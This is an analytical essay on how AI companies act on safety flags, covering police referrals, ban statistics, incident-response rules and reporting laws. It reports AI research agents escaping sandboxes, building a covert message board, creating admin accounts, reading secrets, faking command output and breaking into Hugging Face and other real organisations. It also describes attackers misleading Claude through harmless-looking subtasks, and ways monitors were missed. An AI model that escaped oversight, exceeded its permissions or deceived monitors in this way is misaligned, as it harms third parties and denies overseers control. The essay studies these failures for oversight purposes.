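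We can't tell from the complaint's numbers whether OpenAI had set up these flags to reach anyone. The human review OpenAI described in the month of the lawsuit was for threats to others. If nobody was supposed to receive self-harm flags, the 377 flags were only log entries, and no reviewer ignored them. That would shift the blame from the reviewers to whoever designed the process.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safety measures. The case was then heading for a jury trial. Such suits are no longer unusual. Before the September filings over Tumbler Ridge, Bond counted more than 30 against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot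 users, most of them about ChatGPT.

OpenAI's defence is much the same in both cases: ChatGPT recommended that the user seek help, more than 100 times in one case and more than 500 in the other. This is relevant to whether ChatGPT encouraged the harm, which the plaintiffs also allege, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that nobody at the company stepped in. If a chatbot has recommended professional help to the same person 500 times, the recommendation is probably not working, and the count is a reason for a human to review the conversations.

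### A case where the company acted

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, and that November it published a report on the case, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the users were a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

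During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them instead of waiting until it understood the whole operation. It also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, and afterwards it improved its classifiers. The alert passed through every stage described above, from detection to feedback.

The attackers had made detection difficult by telling Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. An investigator therefore had to look at the pattern of activity, much as Hugging Face later did when it connected several minor signals.

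Still, this case was in some ways easier than Tumbler Ridge. Once investigators had the pattern, they could read in their own logs what the attackers had done, rather than having to predict what a person might do later. Anthropic could also apply the main remedy, a ban, without anybody's help. A mistaken ban on a security tester would have been an annoyance that an appeal could fix, while an unneeded police visit is harder to undo.

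The ten days also start at detection, so they exclude the time the hackers had already been at work, which was long enough for some of the break-ins to succeed. The account is Anthropic's own, and some security researchers complained that it lacked the technical details others would need to check it.

### What ban and appeal figures can show

Bans are far more common than police referrals or ten-day investigations. Anthropic's published figures for the second half of 2025 can be compared with the more recent ones.

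| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 1,000 bans | 36 | 35 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Bans overturned per 1,000 | 1.2 | 3.7 |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the two periods. Banned users were about as likely to appeal as before, but their appeals were three times as likely to succeed. The totals are consistent with either the extra bans being less accurate or the people who decide appeals becoming more lenient.

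If Anthropic overturns a ban only when it was wrong, the reversals mean that at least 42,000 of the bans, or about 0.4%, were mistakes. The real number is probably higher, because so few banned users appeal and reviewers can reject an appeal from someone who did nothing wrong. Some of the users who didn't appeal no doubt knew they deserved the ban, but others may have missed the notice, or found it quicker to open a new account or switch to a competitor.

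If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. That is probably too high, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. The true number could be almost anywhere between 42,000 and 1.2 million. To narrow it down, Anthropic could have different reviewers judge a random sample of all bans, appealed or not.

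Even a perfect count of wrongful bans would leave out violators the company never flagged and bans that were correct but not enough. OpenAI's June 2025 ban was of the second kind, and a table like this one would count it as a success.

### Should companies call the police more often?

Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a short summary of a later Journal report, says OpenAI usually makes 15 to 30 police referrals a year. O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users, so the company refers fewer than one user in six million each year. The summary also says that at a meeting, some employees pushed for more referrals, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

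Government agencies also ask OpenAI for user data in emergencies. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 28 such requests in the first half of 2026. OpenAI may answer them without a court order if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. So the authorities probably ask OpenAI about an emergency more often than OpenAI tells them about one.

One argument for restraint is that some users would be reported by mistake. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit causes them and their families. People could also provoke such visits on purpose. When OpenAI's referral policy attracted attention in 2025, Futurism, a technology news site, asked how the company would stop "swatters", people who make threats in someone else's name so that armed police raid the victim's home.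 It also asked how OpenAI would know where a user was.

Reporting conversations to the police also affects other users. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, including violent thoughts they will never act on. If they expect the police to hear about it, some will stop. They will then lose any benefit they got from the conversation, and the company will lose a warning of possible violence. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, raised a more political objection in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, questioning how far private companies should have to "work on behalf of the state".

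How strong these objections are depends heavily on what share of users banned for violent content go on to attack someone, and nobody has published that figure. Suppose it is one in 1,000, and the police stop half of the attackers they hear about. Referring 2,000 such users would then prevent one attack, but the police would also have to look into 1,998 people who were never going to hurt anyone. Many people would accept that, especially if the attack was on a school. If the share were one in 100,000, preventing one attack would take 200,000 referrals, and the police could hardly look into each one properly.

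OpenAI's critics reply that users have already lost much of their privacy by the time the company considers a referral. About a dozen employees had apparently discussed Van Rootselaar's messages, and the remaining question was whether someone with the power to visit her should also know about them. The comparison with therapy can also be used against OpenAI, which calls conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private but denies having a therapist's duty to warn. A therapist's confidentiality is also very strong, but it commonly has an exception for serious threats against an identifiable person. That exception might not have covered this case if Van Rootselaar never named a target.

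The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's motive was fear of setting a precedent that would oblige it to call the police whenever its security team identified a user planning violence, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI denies that public relations plays any part in these decisions. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the underlying problem is self-regulation, because the people who examine the safety systems also profit from them.

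That is why some critics want the decision taken away from the companies. Van Dort (2026) argues in *Closing the Reporting Gap* for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats, and Eby has called for a single national threshold in Canada. A public rule would also offer something to people concerned about privacy, since users would know in advance what companies could report to the police. But someone would still have to set the threshold, and if legislators chose "credible and imminent", they would be enacting the rule that OpenAI applied in June 2025.

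## What happens when the AI agent itself is flagged?

Stopping an AI agent is a much smaller step than reporting a user to the police, because it exposes nobody's private life and the company can restart the agent if the alert was false. A company should therefore be willing to stop an agent on much weaker evidence than it would want before reporting a user. Yet in the seven weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff caught agents misbehaving three times. OpenAI has not said what its staff did the first time. The second time they let the test continue, and the third time they restarted testing within two days.

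### Four signals in eight weeks

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, many without internet access. But the agents could fetch software packages from a shared service called Artifactory. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a file it lacked. Others found the note and added their own, and these notes became the message board. Agents also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. By late June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, were using the board too.

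OpenAI's technical report describes four occasions on which staff noticed something.

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What they concluded | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Message-board activity and forbidden internet access | An internal team | Not published | Not published |
| 27 June | Alert about scanning of the internal network | On-call responders | ExploitGym agents were the cause, but the run need not stop | Let the run continue |
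| 5 July | Alert after Artifactory failed | Incident responders | Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual use of Artifactory's credentials | Incident responders | ExploitGym agents were the cause | Shut the test down |

The May observation is the least documented. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet, though it is more accurate to say that one team knew.

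The June alert came from a cybersecurity tool that detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones succeed. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network.

A week later the agents were using Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. While restoring it, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and add-ons that let agents run commands on the server. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

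The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July.

OpenAI did not notice the attack. Hugging Face found the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data had been affected. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

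The alert that finally led to a shutdown was about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July. The company describes this attack as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out about the breach.

Even then, responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37, more than five hours after the alert at 12:03. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and created another administrator account. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. Later that day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in, so the companies realised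 they were probably investigating the same incident.

### Why a correct alert did not stop the run

The June alert was correct, and staff investigated it and linked it to its cause, so neither a false alarm nor neglect can explain what happened next. Fatigue may still have made the alert seem less serious, but OpenAI has not published how many other alerts the on-call staff handled that week.

OpenAI gives no reason for their advice to let the run continue. A likely reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so an alert about an agent scanning a network can easily look like a benign positive, a correct detection of something legitimate. But the message board should have cast doubt on that reading, because OpenAI meant the agents to work alone.

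The June investigation was also incomplete, because the responders found out which program caused the alert but not how far it had got. On the evening of 26 June, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to become administrators and had created two administrator accounts. OpenAI reports finding evidence of such an account only on 5 July. If the responders had checked the server's list of users in June, they would probably have seen that this was more than a noisy test.

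They also seem to have asked whether anything had happened that required a stop. As far as they knew on 27 June, the agents had done little damage, but what the agents were likely to do next mattered more. The agents had already got around the separation between sandboxes and were looking for a way further into the network, so there was good reason to expect them to keep trying.

Stopping the run might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI interrupted its cybersecurity tests on 5 July, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. A stop in June would have helped only if someone had investigated why the agents were talking to each other and kept the tests stopped until they knew.

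### What OpenAI says went wrong

Part of OpenAI's explanation is that what some staff knew about the message board did not reach the leaders responsible for the July response. The May team had seen agents on the board and on the internet, the June responders had seen them spreading through the network, and the July responders had found that agents controlled a server.

The July responders treated the problem as a hacked server, so they repaired the server and left the model unchanged. While the first board and the internet access were still available, OpenAI had trained the agents that later rebuilt the board. Its later review also found training tasks that had rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools failed. Rebuilding Artifactory deleted the old notes, but the agents still had whatever they had learned from using them.

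This explains July better than June, because the June responders knew about the board. OpenAI does not say whether they told anyone senior. Its blog post also concedes slightly more than the technical report it published the same day. The post says some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, while the report says they "could" have.

The other reason is that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these tests. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company prioritized monitoring internal use of its best models and its most advanced training runs, because these could combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. A hacking test in a sealed sandbox presumably looked safer.

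OpenAI had also switched off its usual safeguards for the test, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. That was a good reason to remove a filter that refuses hacking requests, which would have distorted the results, but not to go without a monitor that only watches and wouldn't have affected the agents' scores. The monitor does need extra computing power, which OpenAI currently estimates at about 20% of what the monitored work uses.

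### What a test in hindsight can show

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is probably true, because the agents wrote very openly about their plans. Some noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, then went ahead.

A test like this shows that a monitor can recognise a particular case, but not how well it would do on a different one, especially if its makers have studied the case. When OpenAI reviewed its past runs, it deliberately made its monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If the monitor now in use has the same improvements, its success on this test is weaker evidence that it would catch other kinds of behaviour.

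It also leaves out false alarms. A monitor that paged staff about every ExploitGym run would also have caught this one, but staff would have stopped responding. To judge the claim, outsiders would need to know how many other times the monitor would have paged staff in the same weeks.

Even a perfect monitor would only have produced an alert. The June alert came two weeks before the first Hugging Face server was compromised, far more warning than "more than a day", but staff decided the run could continue. The hindsight test therefore supports OpenAI's point about monitoring but provides little evidence about the failure to act.

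Anthropic ran a similar test after its own incidents, described below, and got a worse result. Its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. But Anthropic found that its new monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the most worrying case, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated that claim as true.

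OpenAI's monitors could have a similar weakness if an agent's reasoning is misleading. An agent that wanted to deceive humans would be a harder test for them than the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which tried to hide their cheating mainly from the program that scored them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), by METR and Redwood, reports that those agents tampered with some logs and faked the output of some commands, but only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

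### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI announced its new procedure for severe alerts on 18 August. It works as follows.

1. OpenAI's layered monitors, from the activation probes up to the automated investigators, look for anything suspicious.
2. If the concern holds up, the system notifies staff. OpenAI's goal is to do this within 30 minutes of the concern surfacing.
3. If the agent has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
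4. Those teams then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The procedure covers tool use in training and tests by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models as capable as Astra, it covers all tool use.

The last step makes stopping the default when people are unsure or short of time. The June responders apparently thought they needed a reason to stop the run, but under the new rule they would have needed a reason to continue it. They could not have shown that the June alert was false, because it was true. On 19 July, the rule would have led to a pause by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

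But it is unclear whether the rule would have applied on either date. OpenAI says the rule is for alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors, and both alerts came from a cybersecurity tool. The company is also developing criteria for escalating other security signals, such as unauthorised coordination between agents, which would cover a message board.

Half an hour is short for this kind of investigation. In the Anthropic incidents, single runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody can read that much in 30 minutes. Responders will often have to rely on an automated investigator's summary, or pause because they haven't finished. The rule is designed to make them pause in that case, but pausing will become disruptive if most pages are false, and OpenAI has not published how many are.

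The term "false positive" may also create a loophole. In a hacking test, a responder could call an alert false because the agent was "only doing the test", even though the monitor had correctly detected it leaving its sandbox. Something similar has happened at Anthropic, where automated monitors check training environments, the tasks and simulated settings in which its models learn, for flaws that reward cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI could do the same by requiring responders to show that the agent stayed within its permissions before they dismiss an alert.

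### Who can stop a run, and who can restart it

In June, the on-call staff "advised" that the run need not stop, but OpenAI does not say whom they advised or whether they could have stopped it themselves. Under the new procedure, anyone who receives a page can end the experiment.

They may also need better tools for doing so. In July there was no single run to stop, because agents from many separate runs were working together. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the incident, but then found another version still in use on 29 July. It is now building tools that can halt every run of a given test or type of agent at once.

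The rules for restarting are less definite. OpenAI promises to clarify who may approve a restart, but its published plan does not name a person or a team. The power to approve a restart matters at least as much as the power to stop. When the tests resumed on 7 July, the known holes had been patched, but nobody in charge had asked how so many supposedly isolated agents had learned of them. OpenAI now decides separately whether to restart each kind of work and sets conditions for networks, monitoring and review. These conditions are stricter than July's, but they mostly concern the agents' environment. A rule that also required an explanation of the agents' behaviour before any restart would have been more likely to expose the message board.

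### What outside critics found missing

Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI clearly told the agents what was off limits. A responder's decision is much simpler when an agent has broken an explicit instruction than when the responder has to guess what the test allowed.

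ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study. According to The Next Web, he also wants a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states have told the company to preserve its documents.

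These records would show the agents' decisions, but the human decisions matter most here. OpenAI has published many technical details of how the agents got in and almost nothing about what its staff were thinking. Knowing why the on-call team considered the June activity acceptable, and whether the May team told anyone, would help other companies more than another list of software flaws.

The independent investigation could not supply them. METR and Redwood had access to about 1,300 records of agents at work and spoke to staff, and they took no payment. But their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and all four signals fall outside those dates. Greenblatt adds that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its planned remedies were also out of scope, and that the investigators did not check OpenAI's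 own report. What we know about who saw what, and what they did, therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own account. Parts of that account are embarrassing enough to be credible, but OpenAI could still have left out other facts.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, welcomes the pauses and the spending on safeguards, but thinks OpenAI is treating a deep problem with its models as ordinary engineering. If he is right, faster alerts will mainly give more time to work on that problem.

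### A model that OpenAI did pause

On 20 July, the day it connected its agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it had earlier paused a different deployment. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on one task for a long time. OpenAI suspended access after staff saw kinds of failure that its tests had not caught.

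The pause had a real downside because the model was valuable. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the model's mathematical work had led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about distances between points.

During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of an agent's actions instead of each step alone, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. Then it restored limited access. OpenAI says the model's improvement on the new tests carried over to safer behavior in later use.

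In this case, OpenAI responded to what staff saw by pausing, changing the model and restarting under new conditions. After 5 July it also paused, but it changed the server, not the model. Since OpenAI handled both cases, a general unwillingness to stop cannot be the whole explanation.

The setting may have made the difference. Someone who gives a model office work or mathematics can usually tell when it has done something they didn't ask for. ExploitGym runs had no user, and the agents were assigned to break into things, so their misbehaviour was hard to distinguish from doing the task well. This suggests that hacking tests need clearer written limits than other work, because common sense is a poor guide to what they allow.

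### Incidents that raised no alert

Anthropic, by contrast, had no alerts to act on. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, it began searching records of its past cybersecurity tests for cases where its model Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

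An outside partner, Irregular, supplied the tests, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. In one incident, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, it broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped once it identified the target as real.

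Nobody noticed any of this for up to three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only used software to review a sample of the records afterwards.

Random sampling works badly for events this rare. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. For an even chance, Anthropic would have needed to review about 11% of all runs, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

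Reviewing everything can also miss incidents. The July search used an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent missed some. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which would have taken people about 1.5 million hours to read at ten minutes each, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

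Anthropic acted quickly once it had its first suspicions. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the first day of the search, because some records suggested that Claude might have been online. It confirmed the three incidents the next day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. OpenAI's on-call staff had made the opposite choice in June with firmer evidence. But unlike them, Anthropic's staff had just read about Hugging Face and knew how such an incident could end.

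In July, Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mostly on the faulty test setup, because Claude had repeatedly written that it thought it was in a simulation. After further experiments, the company concluded that Claude had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing good evidence that the internet was real. Sealing the sandbox is therefore not enough, because it would not make the model more careful the next time a sandbox leaks. Anthropic has since added tests for both tendencies and given METR access that extends beyond the dates of the incidents and includes interviews with employees.

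Anthropic has also begun stopping agents in its own tests before alerting a person. A new classifier monitors agents for aggressive sandbox probing, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect and ends the task. The company loses a test run, but the agent has stopped even if the person is asleep or misjudges the alert. OpenAI says it also wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Until it has that, an agent can keep working while people assess the alert.

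## When must a flag be reported outside the company?

OpenAI wrote its own rules for when to call the police and when to stop an agent. A few laws, however, require a company to report what it has found to an outside body. These laws cover only a small share of flags, mostly because they apply after someone has been harmed.

### Triggers, deadlines and recipients

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest reporting duty. Under Article 55, as The Next Web notes, companies must report serious incidents involving general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act's only deadline is "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets the exact number of days.

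California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the largest models, and an older federal law covers child sexual abuse material on any online service. Canada has only a bill, C-34, which the government introduced four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force |
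| EU code of practice | Serious incident, sorted by type of harm | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Same | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an authority such as the police | In force |
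| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | State Department of Financial Services | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| US federal law on child sexual abuse material | Actual knowledge of apparent material | As soon as reasonably possible | CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) | In force |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | User expresses suicidal or violent intent | Immediately | The user, whom the service must direct to a human crisis worker | In committee |

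The Canadian row differs from the others. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is immediately available. In the law firm's reading, the bill otherwise relies on published statistics and safety plans instead of reports on individual incidents. If the bill had been law in June 2025, ChatGPT would have had to direct Van Rootselaar to a crisis worker, but OpenAI could still have decided not to call the police.

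The bill will not become law soon. The House of Commons heritage committee will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). In June, Cheng reported for Reuters that officials expected the bill to take about a year to pass and the new regulator another 18 months to set up, so the regulator would be ready around the end of 2028. British Columbia's attorney general wants something stronger and has asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to technology companies like any others, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026).

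### Why most flags are not incidents

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that has directly or indirectly led to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A user who describes a shooting has not yet caused any of these. If the user later kills someone, the company may have to report the death within ten days, but by then the flag has lost most of its value as a warning.

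California's definition is narrower. It has four parts:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

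Only the last of the four can apply before anyone is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in was one of the most serious failures any AI company has disclosed, yet OpenAI could argue that it fits none of them. Nobody was injured, the damage was probably far below $1 billion, and METR and Redwood concluded that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. A regulator might answer that faking command output is deception regardless of motive, but would still have to show the increased risk.

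The deadlines also depend on what the company knows. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours from when it determines that one has occurred. If a reviewer closes a correct alert as a false positive, the deadline may never start to run. It is unclear whose knowledge counts. At OpenAI, what one team saw in May did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident. A company that shares information poorly could get more time to report than a well-organised one, unless regulators treat what any employee knows as known to the company.

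The federal law on child sexual abuse material has a plainer version of the same weakness. It requires companies to report what they find but not to look for it. This is partly deliberate, because if the government made companies search, courts might treat them as its agents and apply the constitutional limits on warrantless searches. Canada may face a similar question, since Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect.

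### Models that were never on sale

The EU's duties apply to a model once a company places it on the market. As The Next Web points out, OpenAI has said that the main driver of the Hugging Face intrusion was an unreleased internal research model. If being unreleased exempts a model, the AI Act requires a report when a customer's chatbot causes serious harm but not when a more capable model causes the same harm from inside the company that built it.

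The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". One could argue that a test that reaches the live internet and breaks into a real company counts as real-world testing. But the Act's definition of such testing describes planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape is not a planned trial. California's law doesn't have this gap, because it covers a developer's frontier models whether or not they are on sale. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

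The European Commission is now testing how far its AI law reaches. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews account, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office requested information after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

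On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

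Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could get around the research exemption by treating the break-ins as evidence that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Lawyers dispute whether the Act can be applied this way, as *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports. On this theory, the Commission would not need to show that a particular alert was reportable. It could ask why nobody expected that agents trained to hack would get out. But if it wins on that ground, companies still won't know which internal alerts they must report.

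### What happened to 20 million reports a year

A report helps only if the recipient can act on it. The longest experience with this problem comes from the CyberTipline, which collects companies' reports of child sexual abuse material and passes them to police.

Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), of the Stanford Internet Observatory, interviewed police officers, company staff and NCMEC employees for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. They found that police received far more reports than they could investigate and had trouble telling which ones mattered. Two reports could look equally serious, even though one would lead to a child in immediate danger and the other to nothing beyond the original file. Interviewees estimated that about 5% to 8% of US reports end in an arrest.

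Apart from their volume, many reports were a problem because they lacked basic information about the user or the file. Companies also often failed to state whether an employee had looked at the file before sending it. If nobody had, NCMEC generally could not open it and the police might need a warrant, so omitting this information could delay an investigator by days.

The study is now partly out of date. The CyberTipline received 36 million reports in 2023 but about 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC let companies bundle many copies of one viral file into a single report. A less welcome cause is that Meta, long the largest source of reports, has encrypted more of its users' messages and can no longer scan them in the same way.

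Reports connected with generative AI grew from 67,000 in 2024 to more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned material it collected to train AI models. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had set a low threshold to avoid missing anything, and that NCMEC could do little with the reports because Amazon did not say where the files came from, which left the police with almost nothing to investigate.

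OpenAI's reports to the CyberTipline also rose, from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025. More users and more ways to upload images probably explain much of the rise. The law requires these reports. When OpenAI can decide for itself, it usually makes 15 to 30 police referrals a year. Threats of violence are harder to judge because they require a prediction, whereas software can match a known abuse image against a database, and possessing the image is already a crime. But the comparison gives some idea of how much a legal duty could change what companies send to the police.

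### Takáts's model of crying wolf

Banks have had a similar duty for decades. They must report transactions that look like money laundering to the government, which fines them if they miss one. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) presents the first formal model of how this affects the quality of the reports.

In the model, a bank monitors a transaction, gets an imperfect signal, high or low, of whether it is money laundering, and decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not the signal, and chooses how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it later prosecutes a transaction that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

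The same reasoning applies to an AI company. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 users for violent content and 10 of them intend an attack. The company's reviewers judge each user correctly 90% of the time. They will judge 108 users dangerous, including 9 of the 10 who intend an attack, and the other 892 harmless, including the tenth.

If the company refers only the 108, one referral in 12 is a real attacker. If it refers all 1,000, one in 100 is, the same rate as before the review. Suppose the police can properly investigate only 108 people. With the shorter list, they reach 9 of the 10 attackers. With the full list, they have to choose 108 names at random, and on average they reach about one attacker.

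Whether the company refers a user depends on the fine for staying silent. The average cost of silence is the chance that the user is dangerous, times the chance that the silence comes to light, times the fine. Suppose a referral costs $100 in staff time and silence about a real attacker comes to light half the time. If the fine is between $2,400 and about $178,000, it is cheaper for the company to refer only the users who look dangerous. Above that range, it is cheaper to refer everyone, including users who look harmless.

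Takáts therefore suggests two remedies, lower fines and a small fee per report. The fee would make the sender pay something for diluting everyone else's reports. More surprisingly, the model also implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government will investigate a more harmful crime harder anyway, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to be found out, and the same fine pushes it further towards reporting everything.

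The evidence for the model is suggestive. In the United States, fines rose after the Patriot Act of 2001 and banks filed more reports. Prosecutions for money laundering fell, even though estimates of the amount laundered stayed stable. Regulators also complained of "defensive filing". But prosecutors had other reasons to change their priorities after 2001, and prosecutions are only a rough measure of how informative the reports were.

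Italian data, by contrast, show that pressure to report need not produce junk reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities followed up with some action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's argument, which is about excessive penalties. The Italian banks may have been reporting too little before the inspections, in which case Takáts's model also predicts that more pressure would help.

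### Would AI companies flood the police?

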